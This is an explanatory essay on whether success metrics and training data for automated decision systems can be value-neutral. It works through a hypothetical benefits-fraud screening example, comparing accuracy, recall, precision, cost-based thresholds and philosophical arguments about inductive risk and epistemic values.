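# Can success metrics for algorithmic systems be neutral? Value judgements in what is measured and which data are counted

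## What a success metric is and what "neutral" could mean

An automated decision system is software that makes, or advises on, decisions about people, usually by scoring or ranking them. Welfare offices use such systems to choose which claims to check, hospitals to pick patients for extra care, and courts to help decide who waits for trial in jail. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 count in which more than 60% of the US population lived in a jurisdiction that used risk assessment tools before trial. Organisations usually judge whether such a system works by a success metric, which is a number that people use to evaluate the system or that developers train it to improve. Accuracy is the most familiar success metric, and others include error rates, costs saved and clicks.

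People disagree about whether algorithms can be neutral. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the US Congress in 2018 that the company provides search results "in a neutral way". A year earlier, the writer Cathy O'Neil had said that no algorithm is morally neutral. Phillips-Brown (2023) contrasts such remarks in *Algorithmic neutrality* and points out that nobody had systematically studied the general notion. Some of the disagreement is real, and some of it arises because people use "neutral" to mean different things.

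### How people build a system, and where they choose

A benefits office that receives more applications than its staff can check might want software to pick out the ones worth a second look. Before anyone writes code, the office has to define what the software should predict. It must decide whether to look only for fraud or for honest mistakes as well, and whether underpaying a claimant counts as an error in the same way as overpaying one.

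Developers call this step problem formulation. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, drew on six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team and found that people negotiate the formulation as they go, rarely with explicit moral considerations in mind. They open with the example of an employer who wants to hire "good" sales staff, perhaps personable ones, but has no measure of personable and settles for software that predicts sales figures. Liu and colleagues go further and call formalising a problem a policy intervention in itself, because a numerical frame promotes some of an organisation's goals and neglects others. It can also obscure options. Where help is scarce, for example, providing more of it might do more good than rationing it better.

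The formulation ends with a target variable, the recorded outcome that developers train the system to predict. Often what matters is not recorded, so they use a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for it. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) gives the example of a bank that cares about creditworthiness and predicts missed loan payments. The benefits office would probably predict whether an inspector found an error above a certain sum, and somebody would have to choose that sum.

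The data are the records the institution already has. Most institutional records exist for administration, as Liu and colleagues note. Hospitals keep detailed cost records because they bill insurers, so a developer who wants to predict illness easily ends up predicting cost instead. The benefits office has records of errors only from the files its staff chose to open in earlier years. If they mostly opened files from self-employed people, the records will show many errors by that group and few by anyone else, regardless of who actually makes more errors.

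Training adjusts a learning algorithm's formula until its predictions fit past records as closely as possible, and somebody also chose how to measure that closeness. Developers choose the inputs too. Wang, Landers and colleagues (2022), in *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, describe a stroke-risk model in which colon cancer screening and sinusitis were statistically significant predictors. They consider neither relevant to strokes. Both are signs that a person uses a lot of health care, so the model may work less well for people with poor access to doctors.

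The trained system gives every application a score, but someone has to set the threshold above which staff will act. The threshold may come from a budget (the office can afford 100 checks) or from weighing false alarms against missed cases. Sometimes its origin is unclear, as Liu and colleagues report for the thresholds in a matrix that circulates widely among jurisdictions and turns scores from the Public Safety Assessment, a US pretrial risk tool, into recommendations for judges.

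Developers normally test a system on past cases held back from training and count how often it agrees with the record. Passi and Barocas warn that this count cannot reveal labelling mistakes if the same process mislabelled the training and test cases in the same way. For example, if an office has always overlooked a certain kind of error, its system will overlook that error too and still get an excellent test result.

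The count may also be too coarse to show differences between groups. Wang and colleagues examined four models that predict which patients will return to hospital within 30 days, and found no validation study that compared the models' performance for Black and white patients. A good result on old records also doesn't show how people will use the scores. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which judges read descriptions of invented defendants, some of which included an estimate of the risk of reoffending. The estimate lowered the probability of incarceration from 59.5% to 44.4% for affluent defendants, but raised it from 45.8% to 61.2% for relatively poor defendants.

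### Three systems and a thousand applications

Suppose the office receives 1,000 applications, of which 30 contain serious errors. Suppose, generously, that everyone agrees on what "serious" means and that a full audit has found all 30. The base rate, the share of cases in which the predicted outcome occurs, is 3%. System A flags none of the applications. System B flags 100, of which 24 contain serious errors. System C flags 40, of which 15 do.

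Five common metrics describe how well such systems perform. Accuracy is the share of all applications that a system sorts correctly, by flagging faulty ones and leaving sound ones alone. Recall is the share of faulty applications that it flags, and the false negative rate is the share that it misses, so the two add up to 100%. Precision is the share of flagged applications that are faulty. The false positive rate is the share of sound applications that the system flags.

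| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications flagged | 0 | 100 | 40 |
| Faulty applications found (of 30) | 0 | 24 | 15 |
| Sound applications flagged (of 970) | 0 | 76 | 25 |
| Accuracy | 97% | 91.8% | 96% |
| Recall | 0% | 80% | 50% |
| False negative rate | 100% | 20% | 50% |
| Precision | undefined | 24% | 37.5% |
| False positive rate | 0% | 7.8% | 2.6% |

System A, which flags nobody, has the highest accuracy, followed by C and then B. Recall reverses this order. C has higher precision than B, and precision is undefined for A because it has no flags to evaluate. Each of the three vendors could therefore truthfully advertise that its system ranks first on one of these metrics.

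Accuracy gives this odd result because sound applications outnumber faulty ones by more than thirty to one, and the metric counts leaving a sound one alone the same as catching a faulty one. B sorts 918 applications correctly (24 faulty, 894 sound), 52 fewer than A, which flags nothing. Yet B does much better than chance at finding errors. A clerk who pulled 100 files at random would expect to find about three serious errors, and B finds 24.

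Choosing between B and C is harder. B finds nine more errors but also subjects 51 more blameless applicants to a check, so whether it is better depends on how much worse a missed error is than a needless check. Hospitals face the same kind of trade-off. Liu and colleagues report that the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used warning system for a life-threatening condition, missed 67% of the patients with sepsis in an outside evaluation (a recall of 33%) while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients. When alerts are that frequent, staff may learn to ignore them.

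*Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) argues that the criteria developers value are usually vague, and that developers can specify them in radically different ways. "Works well" is one such criterion. The figures above treat all applicants as a single group; calibration and the various fairness criteria, which compare groups, add further ways to specify "works well".

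### What "neutral" could mean

In *Liberal Neutrality: A Compelling and Radical Principle*, Gaus remarks that most political philosophers seem to know whether they are for or against neutrality, but that there is considerable confusion about what it is. Four senses of neutrality matter for metrics and data, and a metric can be neutral in one sense but not in another.

A metric is value-free if people can choose it without making any moral or political judgement. Philosophers of science have long debated a value-free ideal for research. As Sterkenburg (2025) explains in *Values in Machine Learning*, this ideal has always allowed epistemic values, meaning standards thought to help find the truth, such as accuracy, consistency or simplicity. It excludes other values only from the inference itself, and everyone accepts that they may guide the choice of what to study. Sterkenburg also sets aside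 the objection that every system involves values in a causal sense, which is trivially true because somebody decided to build it for some purpose and it has effects that people care about. The interesting question is whether a designer's reasons for preferring one metric to another have to include moral or political ones.

Phillips-Brown considers a system neutral only if values external to its aim play no role in how it delivers results. A photocopier that won't copy banknotes is not neutral, because protecting the currency is not part of the aim of copying. Phillips-Brown treats neutrality and fairness as separate, and few people would call the photocopier unfair. A search engine's aim is to return relevant results, but relevance has several dimensions. For the query "hurricane", one page may be more detailed and another may cover a better-known storm. The aim of relevance doesn't determine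 how much each dimension counts, so the ranking has to depend on some other value.

"Find the faulty applications" looks much the same, because the aim alone does not rank B above C. Phillips-Brown's argument still allows a narrower, "local" neutrality, which excludes one particular kind of value, such as the operator's profits or party loyalties. Officials and companies who call a system neutral may mean only this, and they may be right.

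A metric, or the rule built on it, is even-handed if it applies in the same way to everyone. *Liberal Neutrality* (Patten, 2012) develops a related idea for states and their citizens' ways of life. A local authority might open a field to any team sport on equal terms. The many softball players get their games, but the few would-be cricketers can never raise two sides. The results differ even though the authority has treated both groups alike. Neutral intentions do not guarantee equal treatment either. Patten imagines legislators who establish the majority's church only to strengthen the state's authority, with no view on whether its teaching is true. Their policy favours one creed even though their reason for it does not.

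Neutrality in effect is a stricter standard, which requires that no group gains or loses. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 applicants are self-employed, their irregular incomes make the forms harder to fill in, and they receive 60 of System B's 100 flags. The same threshold applies to everyone, but 30% of the self-employed face a check, compared with 5% of other applicants. The standard also needs a baseline, because a group gains or loses only by comparison with something. Comparing System B with last year's inspectors, random checks or no checks at all would give a different answer each time. Patten doubts that liberal states could accept this standard for all policies, since almost any policy, including the protection of basic liberties, makes some ways of life easier and others harder.

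Finally, a metric is mutually acceptable if every reasonable party could agree to it. The idea comes from the tradition of public reason, in which rules must be justifiable to everyone they bind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Public Reason* places this standard between consent and truth, because the test is neither whether people have actually agreed to a rule nor simply whether the rule is morally correct. A claimant who resents every inspection might still have to grant that choosing files by lot is fair. That agreement would rest on a shared value, equality, so a metric can be mutually acceptable without being value-free.

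### What "political" could mean

Critics who call a metric political may mean that it distributes benefits and burdens among people who disagree about who should receive which. Choosing B over C is political in this sense, even if nobody in the office thinks of it that way, because 51 more people with sound applications will have to find their payslips and wait. Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* compares the arrival of machine learning in government to a new budget rule or a change in welfare benefits, because it creates winners and losers across a population.

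They may also mean that the choice needs an accountable public decision. This requires a further argument, because it is a claim about who should decide and how. A hospital's alarm threshold, for example, divides burdens between patients and nurses, yet many people would still leave it to clinicians. For government systems, Pamuk argues that officials should have to justify why they set a system up to optimise a particular metric, and how that affects different groups, to bodies that can question and sanction them. The British government's 2020 grading algorithm, which replaced cancelled school-leaving exams, shows the sort of pressure officials can face. It gave almost 40% of students lower grades than they expected and led to resignations.

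### Four positions

Those who separate measurement from values hold that counting errors is a factual task, and that moral and political judgements belong in the goals and thresholds set around it. Some philosophers, including Johnson in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, reply that values also enter the internal design choices, so every metric contains a value judgement. More political critics see deciding what to count as an exercise of power. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) similarly argues that even accuracy and efficiency become politically loaded once researchers prioritise them. Others, whose position is close to Pamuk's, give up on value-free metrics and ask whether the people who choose a metric can justify it to those who live with the results.

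## The case for keeping measurement separate from values

People who want to keep measurement separate from values agree that choosing between System B and System C requires a value judgement, but they don't think the analyst has to make it. In their view, once someone with the authority to decide has said how much a missed error matters compared with a needless check, the analyst can find the better system using only evidence and arithmetic. Statisticians should then reach the same answer whether or not they support the policy.

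### Values choose the question

The sociologist Max Weber gave this idea its classic form in the early twentieth century. He argued that people can use science to find out which means will achieve an end, what side effects to expect and whether two of their ends conflict, but not which end to choose. Weber accepted that researchers' convictions shape which questions they ask, but thought those convictions should not influence the answers.

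As Johnson points out, any finite set of observations fits more than one hypothesis, so scientists need further standards for choosing among them. The usual list comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who in 1977 proposed accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness (roughly, a theory's power to lead to new findings). Later philosophers treated these as the standard epistemic values. Because these criteria can conflict, Kuhn wrote in a passage Sterkenburg quotes that they "function not as rules, which determine choice, but as values, which influence it".

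Developers appeal to similar standards. Those who prefer a simple formula often explain that complicated ones fit accidents in the old records and then do badly on new cases. Anyone who wants accurate predictions has that reason, whatever their politics, and Sterkenburg notes that machine learning textbooks offer many like it. He also borrows a distinction between the reasons that motivate a choice and the reasons that justify it. A politician who owns nursing homes might vote to expand health care for the elderly to make money, but unmet need could still justify the vote. Similarly, a developer whose employer wants a cheap product may choose a method that is also the best for finding the truth. The value-free ideal is most plausible as a claim about justification. Sterkenburg does not endorse it for machine learning, because he thinks putting epistemic ideas into practice inevitably brings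 in other judgements.

### Probabilities instead of verdicts

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that accepting a hypothesis involves a value judgement, because how much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and leave the decision to those who have to act.

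Jeffrey's example was the hypothesis that a polio vaccine contains no active virus. A physician about to inoculate a child needs much more certainty than a vet about to inoculate a monkey, so no single verdict from the laboratory could suit them both. The laboratory can serve both by reporting a probability, which each can combine with what is at stake in their own case.

The benefits office's software could likewise report that an application has a 12% chance of containing a serious error, and the office could decide what to do about it. Johnson considers a similar proposal, which would confine the value-free ideal to updating probabilities on fixed evidence. She allows that the ideal might be salvageable in this form but thinks the restriction would make machine learning programs extremely limited in use. Her objection seems right for software that stops a payment by itself, unless someone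 outside the development team has set the cut-off. The restriction is less of a problem for a tool that shows its probabilities to a caseworker.

Critics also object that settling on a figure such as 12% means accepting a claim. Gregor Betz answered this kind of objection in his 2013 paper *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal*. He argued that scientists can weaken a claim until nobody could reasonably doubt it, for example by giving a range instead of a number or by stating the assumptions a result depends on. He pointed to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's guidance to its authors on wording uncertain findings. Scientists can then rely on the hedged claim as people rely on everyday facts, without first asking what would happen if it were false.

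Hedging can make a claim less useful, though. If the office checks every application with more than a 10% chance of error, staff know to check one estimated at between 12% and 20%, but can't tell whether to check one estimated at between 5% and 30%.

Betz defends value-free science partly on political grounds. He argues that in a democracy, legitimate institutions should set collective goals, and that experts who build their own values into their findings take some of that power for themselves. The case for value-free measurement therefore rests on a value judgement about who should decide. An analyst can accept that judgement without having a view on how many benefit claims the office should check.

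### Bringing the objective into the open

When a manager hires people who seem like "good workers", it may be impossible to find out what the manager was looking for. Even the manager may not know. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, argue that software removes some of this vagueness, because developers cannot train it without specifying an outcome. In their example, a police department wants to hire good officers. Some officers make a lot of arrests and others are good at building rapport with the community. If the department trains its software to predict arrests, it will tend to hire people who make arrests, and critics can see that this is the goal even if they think it is a terrible one.

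Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish two algorithms that people often confuse. The screener scores each applicant. The trainer mechanically produces the screener from past data, once people have chosen which past cases, outcome and inputs to give it. Auditors can therefore trace a gap between groups to one of these choices, or conclude that it comes from disadvantages outside the decision process, such as worse schools.

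An auditor who has the firm's data and objective can train a second screener. If it predicts much better than the firm's own, the firm's developers were either careless or hiding something. The auditor can also train a screener to predict a different outcome and see how the hiring gap changes. If the firm says it chose punctuality as the outcome because it values punctuality most, its past appraisals and promotions may show otherwise.

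All this depends on access to the records, and Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require firms to store their training data and make it available for examination. They acknowledge that constantly retrained systems, such as those that place online advertisements, may leave no fixed version to inspect. They also call it naive, even dangerous, to equate "algorithmic" with "objective". They argue that software can make value judgements easier to find, but this does little for a rejected applicant who cannot see the records.

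An explicit objective also lets analysts calculate how much of one goal people must give up to get more of another. Kleinberg and colleagues cite earlier research on pretrial release in New York, which found that courts could in principle jail 42% fewer people without increasing crime by detaining the defendants with the highest predicted risk. Officials would still have to decide whether they wanted that trade-off.

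### From stated costs to a threshold

Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, take the division of labour further. They regard algorithms as encoded policy choices and want designers to start from the consequences of those choices. Policymakers would state the costs and benefits of each possible result, and analysts would look for the rule with the highest expected benefit.

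Suppose the benefits office decides that a check costs £40, including staff time and the trouble it causes the applicant, and that finding a serious error is worth £400. Not checking has a value of £0. Let *r* be the probability that a particular application contains a serious error.

1. If the application is faulty, a check gains £400 minus £40, or £360. This happens with probability *r*.
2. If the application is sound, the check loses £40. This happens with probability 1 − *r*.
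3. The expected gain from checking is therefore 360*r* − 40(1 − *r*), which simplifies to 400*r* − 40.
4. The expected gain is positive when *r* is greater than 40/400, or 10%.

The office should check only applications with more than a 10% chance of serious error. With costs of this form, the threshold is the cost of acting divided by the benefit of acting when action is needed. In Corbett-Davies and colleagues' example of diabetes screening, if early treatment is worth 50 times the cost of a test, doctors should test everyone whose risk is at least 2%.

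An earlier version by Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) contains a more general formula, with a benefit for each of the two right decisions and a harm for each of the two wrong ones. The threshold is the benefit of rightly leaving a case alone plus the harm of wrongly acting, divided by the sum of all four amounts. Accuracy is the special case in which both mistakes are equally bad and both right decisions are equally good, so the threshold is 50%. An office that cared only about accuracy would check an application only if it was more likely than not to be faulty. Most of the applications that B and C flagged did not meet that standard, which is why System A scored best on accuracy.

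Stating the costs also settles the choice between B and C. The table shows the gain from each system over the 1,000 applications, assuming each error still costs £400.

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net benefit if a check costs £40 | £0 | £5,600 | £4,400 |
| Net benefit if a check costs £100 | £0 | −£400 | £2,000 |

B makes 60 more checks than C and finds nine more errors, worth £3,600, so it is the better system if a check costs less than £60. Officials might disagree about whether a check costs £40 or £100 once the applicant's wait is counted, but they shouldn't need to argue about the figures in the table.

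The calculation also works in reverse, from an existing threshold to the trade-off it implies, which is useful when nobody remembers why the threshold was chosen. Corbett-Davies and colleagues discuss a recommendation to screen people for diabetes if their risk is at least 1.5%. By the formula, that threshold makes sense if finding a case early is worth about 67 tests. A court that detains defendants at a 25% risk of violent crime is, as Corbett-Davies and Goel put it, willing to detain four people to prevent one additional crime. People who think four is too many or too few can then dispute that number.

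The method only works if the probabilities are right. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe a diabetes model that uses age and body mass index but not race. Among people it assigns a 1.5% risk, the actual rate is about 1% for White patients and 3% for Asian patients. Analysts can find this factual error by comparing predictions with results, even if they disagree about the value of a test. Whether to correct it by adding race to the model is a separate question, and doing so has legal and social drawbacks.

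Real decisions are also messier than the formula. Corbett-Davies and Goel list several complications:

- A decision may cost some people more than others.
- The decision-maker may prefer a certain result to a gamble with a higher average payoff.
- There may not be enough money to help or check everyone above the threshold.
- A decision about one person may affect other people.

*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) adds that a rule's immediate benefits may be a poor guide to its long-term ones. Analysts can include many of these complications in the calculation, but only if somebody states more values. The £400 figure above, for instance, gives the same weight to an error that leaves a family without rent money as to one that costs the office a few hundred pounds.

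### What kind of neutrality this secures

The result is value-free in a conditional sense, because once the costs are given, the analyst can justify the threshold without further moral or political judgement. If the stated costs count as part of the system's aim, the result also seems to meet Phillips-Brown's definition of neutrality, since no outside value affects it. It is also even-handed, because everyone faces the same threshold.

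A rule that sends everyone with a diabetes risk above 1.5% for testing is not neutral in effect. In the survey data that Corbett-Davies and colleagues use, 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of White Americans are above that threshold, so the rule sends a larger share of Asian Americans for testing. The researchers defend this difference, arguing that it reflects real differences in risk and that changing the thresholds to remove it would harm patients in both groups.

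Defenders of separating measurement from values accept that the goal, the target variable and the weight given to each mistake all depend on values. Their argument also requires someone to have stated the goal fully enough to compute. An analyst can't calculate success at "reduce errors and treat claimants with respect" until somebody has decided how many errors a given amount of respect is worth, and public bodies often haven't decided.

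Whoever states the goal must also be entitled to do so. This requirement may cause little trouble in diabetes screening, where a clinic could in principle test everyone and the burdens and benefits fall mostly on the patient. College admissions are harder, because places are limited and people disagree about how to balance academic preparation against diversity. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest adapting the democratic procedures for drafting laws, including surveys of what the public wants.

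Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2024) tried such a survey in *Learning to Be Fair*. They considered a programme that gives people free rides to court, where missing a date can lead to jail. They estimated that if a $50,000 budget in Santa Clara County, California, went to the rides that most raised attendance per dollar, the programme would spend an average of $6.86 on each White client and $4.54 on each Vietnamese client. Vietnamese clients tend to live farther from the courthouse, so their rides cost more.

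The researchers then asked 297 Americans to choose among five ways to divide the money in an invented county where Black clients lived farther away. The vast majority were willing to give up some court appearances to spend more on Black clients. People within both political parties disagreed widely about how many to give up.

Once the preferences are in a formula, a computer can find the best policy for 1,000 types of client in a second or two. But the formula needs a single set of preferences. The county could average the survey answers or ask its elected officials, and the choice between them might well change who gets the rides.

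## The case that every metric contains value judgements

Measurement can be kept separate from values only if somebody states how bad each kind of mistake is. Often nobody has, and developers still have to decide whether a system is good enough to use. Critics of the value-free ideal argue that evidence alone can't settle this, so developers who think they have avoided a value judgement have made one without noticing.

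### How much evidence is enough

C. West Churchman put forward the best-known argument for this view in 1948, and Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave it its standard form. Rudner did not rely on the role of values in choosing what to study, which defenders of value-free science accept, or on scientists' personal prejudices. His argument concerns the research itself:

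1. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work.
2. Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely.
3. To accept a hypothesis, a scientist therefore has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, in the ordinary ethical sense of "bad".
5. Scientists therefore make value judgements as part of their work.

Rudner compared two factory tests. People want to be very sure before accepting that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, because a mistake could kill someone. They need less certainty to accept that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Statisticians often use a conventional cut-off instead of asking how bad a mistake would be, but Rudner quoted a textbook's admission that there was "nothing sacred" about the usual figures.

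The philosopher Carl Hempel later coined the term inductive risk for the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Johnson applies the idea to software that recognises human shapes. An accuracy of 75% might be acceptable if the software switches on office lights, but a self-driving car that has to avoid pedestrians needs near-perfect accuracy. Testing can measure how accurate the software is, but whether that is good enough depends on what happens when it is wrong.

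### How bad is a missed error?

For the benefits office's three systems, the missing judgement is how many needless checks would be as bad as one missed error. Call this number *k*. The total harm a system does, measured in needless checks, is then *k* times the number of errors it misses, plus the number of needless checks it causes.

- System A misses all 30 errors and causes no needless checks, so its harm is 30*k*.
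- System B misses 6 errors and causes 76 needless checks, so its harm is 6*k* + 76.
- System C misses 15 errors and causes 25 needless checks, so its harm is 15*k* + 25.

A does less harm than C when 30*k* is less than 15*k* + 25, or when *k* is below 25/15 (about 1.67). C does less harm than B when 15*k* + 25 is less than 6*k* + 76, or when *k* is below 51/9 (about 5.67). So A does the least harm when *k* is below 1.67, C when it is between 1.67 and 5.67, and B when it is above 5.67.

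| Total harm, in needless checks | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| If *k* = 1 | 30 | 82 | 40 |
| If *k* = 3 | 90 | 94 | 70 |
| If *k* = 10 | 300 | 136 | 175 |

Ranking the systems by accuracy sets *k* at 1, so someone who picks A because it is 97% accurate has relied on that value, perhaps without having thought about it. Someone who values a found error at £400 and puts the cost of a check at £40 sets *k* at 9, because a missed error loses a net £360 and a needless check wastes £40.

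No data can show the right value of *k*. A larger audit would give better estimates of how many errors each system misses, and this might move the crossover points. But the office would still have to decide how many blameless people should have to find their payslips so that one family gets the money it is owed. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, accept that critics have refuted some versions of the argument from inductive risk, but maintain that research involves unavoidable trade-offs that no formal method can resolve.

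The judgement can be rough, though. A claimants' charity might set *k* at 30 and the finance ministry at 8, and both would choose B. Sometimes the choice hardly depends on *k*. A System D that missed five errors and caused 20 needless checks would be better than B and C on both counts, so anyone who considered both kinds of mistake harmful would prefer it. People only need to settle a disagreement about *k* when their values fall on opposite sides of a crossover point.

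### Judgements inside the data

The calculation assumed that 30 applications contained serious errors. Douglas (2000) argues in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that inductive risk also affects how researchers choose methods, describe data and interpret results, before anyone accepts a final conclusion.

The main example is a study of dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. In 1978 Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published the results of feeding dioxin to rats for two years, and regulators relied heavily on their findings. Pathologists re-examined the same slides of female rats' livers in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 for the paper industry, and counted different numbers of tumours each time. The seven experts in 1990 voted on how to classify the slides they couldn't agree on.

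A pathologist who treats every borderline growth as harmless will raise few false alarms but may make dioxin look safer than it is, while one who treats them all as cancer may cause needlessly strict regulation. Douglas reports that the 1990 count led Maine to relax its rules. Hiding which rats had received dioxin would normally make any tendency to over- or undercount affect all the groups equally, but it could not work completely here because pathologists recognised other signs of poisoning in the livers of rats on the higher doses.

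Douglas limits how values may influence pathologists' judgements. A value plays a direct role if it is itself a reason for a conclusion, as when a pathologist classifies a growth as harmless because they want dioxin to be safe. Douglas rules this out when researchers describe data. In an indirect role, values only help researchers decide how to handle the uncertainty that remains after they have considered the evidence.

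Benefits inspectors face similar borderline cases. An applicant with irregular earnings might leave out one week's pay. If inspectors tend to record this as a serious error, the software will learn to flag it. Officials who later set *k* carefully may not know that the inspectors had already judged which mistakes to tolerate.

It may also be unclear what would make the records accurate. Sullivan's *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* discusses a study of racial bias in US police stops by Pierson and colleagues, who had to rely on the race that officers perceived. They suggested asking the people stopped what their race was, or having someone else judge it from a driving licence photo. Each method could give a different answer about how biased the police are, and Sullivan argues that choosing among them involves social and political views about what race is.

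The philosopher Justin Biddle has listed six stages at which developers of machine learning systems have to make value-laden choices about the risk of error. As Sterkenburg quotes them, they are:

1. identifying and framing the problem
2. choosing data and deciding what the model should be able to do
3. designing the algorithm for accuracy and explainability
4. choosing a conception of fairness
5. choosing the form of the outputs
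6. deciding how open to be about the system when deploying it

Sullivan argues that deciding whether to accept a finished model also involves value judgements, and compares a model that detects skin cancer with one said to identify people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. Developers trained both in roughly the same way, but Sullivan thinks accepting the second requires much stronger evidence, partly because people have used supposed links between faces and character to justify racism and eugenics.

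### Does reporting a probability avoid the problem?

Under Jeffrey's proposal to report probabilities instead of verdicts, the analyst would no longer choose *k*. Rudner had already considered a similar idea and replied that the reported probability is itself a claim that somebody has to accept on incomplete evidence.

Johnson describes a continuing debate in which defenders of the value-free ideal say that a probability expresses a degree of confidence, which isn't the same as accepting a hypothesis. Critics answer that real scientists don't have precise probabilities in their heads and have to decide which figure to report. Johnson allows that computers may come closer to the ideal, although people still choose the statistical models the computers use. According to Sterkenburg, even Jeffrey thought the view he had arrived at faced "great difficulties".

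Rudner's reply shows that someone has to settle on a figure, but this proves less than he wanted, because a small error in a probability will seldom matter much. Douglas's point about data is harder to answer. If inspectors record borderline cases as serious errors, the software might report a 12% risk where stricter definitions would have produced 8%. A manager who checks everyone above 10% would then check different people, and couldn't tell why from the reported probability.

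Johnson objects that most deployed programs do more than report probabilities, and adds that a score can carry a lot of authority even when a person makes the final decision, as with COMPAS, a risk tool for criminal courts. This is a good reason not to call a deployed system neutral, no matter who set the threshold for acting on its scores.

Norton (2021), in *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, accuses Rudner of using "scientist" in two senses. Someone who only reports how strongly the evidence supports a hypothesis makes no ethical judgement. The same person makes an ethical judgement when deciding whether to recommend a procedure for making a drug, but makes it as a member of society. Norton adds that most scientific hypotheses, such as those about the spin of electrons, have no obvious human consequences.

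That last point offers little help with automated decision systems, which organisations buy to act on people. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. A vendor who tells a benefits office that a system "works" is more like Steele's adviser than Norton's physicist.

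### Can epistemic values stand apart?

The argument from inductive risk leaves the distinction between epistemic and other values intact. Johnson also argues against the distinction itself, starting from the fact that data always fit more than one hypothesis. Ratti, in *Machine Learning and the Ethics of Induction*, gives the example of a rule for telling French bulldogs from Boston terriers by height and weight. Many rules may misclassify equally few of the dogs already measured, yet classify the next dog differently.

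Developers therefore need assumptions that go beyond the data. Philosophers call these assumptions canons of inductive inference, and Ratti includes the choice between performance measures, such as accuracy and precision, among them. Defenders of the value-free ideal want developers to use only epistemic canons. Johnson draws two objections to this ideal from the philosopher Helen Longino.

The justification argument concerns the reasons for preferring the epistemic canons. Scientists traditionally favour theories consistent with accepted ones. Longino contrasts this with novelty, which some feminist scientists favour because accepted theories have helped to justify the oppression of women. Longino argues that if choosing novelty for this reason is political, so is choosing consistency, because it means being content to build on the existing theories. A choice between canons made for such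 reasons can't be purely epistemic.

According to the constitutive argument, a canon such as simplicity can take on social values from the setting in which people use it. Johnson's example is the sleeping drug Ambien, which the US Food and Drug Administration approved in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. The trials had not accounted for average differences in metabolism between the sexes. Twenty years later, researchers found that doctors were prescribing women nearly twice as much as they should, and that many women still had enough of the drug in their bodies the next morning to impair their driving. Johnson argues that the original researchers kept things simple by treating men as the standard case, so simplicity took on the values of a society that put men first.

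The Ambien case supports the narrower conclusion that values may well have influenced which differences between patients the researchers thought worth checking, since patients differ in too many ways for any trial to test them all. But the shared dose was a factual mistake, and a trial that compared men with women could have exposed it whatever the researchers thought about equality. Norton argues that simplicity leads to the truth only where background facts make a simple answer likely, and in this case they did not.

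Johnson's example from machine learning, the loss function, is stronger. A loss function is the formula a learning algorithm uses to score how bad each wrong prediction is. It should reflect the real losses that mistakes cause, and what counts as a loss depends on what people care about. The benefits office's *k* could be part of such a formula.

### No free lunch

Critics can reply to historical examples that other scientists, in other circumstances, could have avoided values. Ravit Dotan therefore used a mathematical result, the no-free-lunch theorem. In David Wolpert's 1996 version, all learning algorithms have the same expected accuracy on unseen cases if every possible pattern of outcomes is equally likely.

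Suppose three new applications arrive, each either sound or faulty, which makes eight possible patterns. A program that predicts "sound" for all three gets three right in one pattern, two right in three patterns, one right in another three, and none right in the last. Its average across the eight patterns is 1.5. Any other set of predictions has the same average, even if a program arrived at it by studying thousands of old files.

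Sterkenburg divides Dotan's argument into three steps. First, without assumptions about the problem, accuracy gives no reason to prefer one hypothesis to another. Second, other epistemic standards, such as simplicity, need a justification that doesn't rely on accuracy, and one is hard to find. Third, non-epistemic values are natural candidates to provide that justification.

Sterkenburg objects that treating all patterns as equally likely amounts to assuming that the past provides no information about the future, in which case nobody could learn anything. A weaker theorem shows, without this assumption, that for every learning algorithm there are possible situations in which it will probably do badly. Developers therefore still need assumptions, but they can choose them because they believe them to be true of the subject.

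His example is a program that Yann LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 to read handwritten digits from US postcodes. They designed its network around facts about images, such as the fact that a digit shifted slightly is still the same digit. Their reason was epistemic, since they expected this design to help the program read new digits correctly.

### What the learning rule can justify

Sterkenburg also defends the general rules by which programs learn. One of the most basic, empirical risk minimisation, takes a fixed set of candidate formulas and picks the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. Mathematicians have proved that this works if the set is simple enough and the cases come independently from the same source. Under these conditions, for any margin *ε* and any small probability *δ*, a large enough sample ensures with probability at least 1 − *δ* that the chosen formula's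 error rate on new cases is within *ε* of the lowest in the set.

The guarantee requires a simple set, so it gives developers a mathematical justification for preferring simplicity. Sterkenburg therefore thinks that Johnson is too quick to infer the presence of social values from the need for canons. He similarly argues that if no epistemic reason can solve Hume's problem of induction, which asks what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past, social values can't solve it either.

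The guarantee does not ensure that the best formula in the set is any good, and it may not apply to the benefits office, whose old records are not a random sample of applications.

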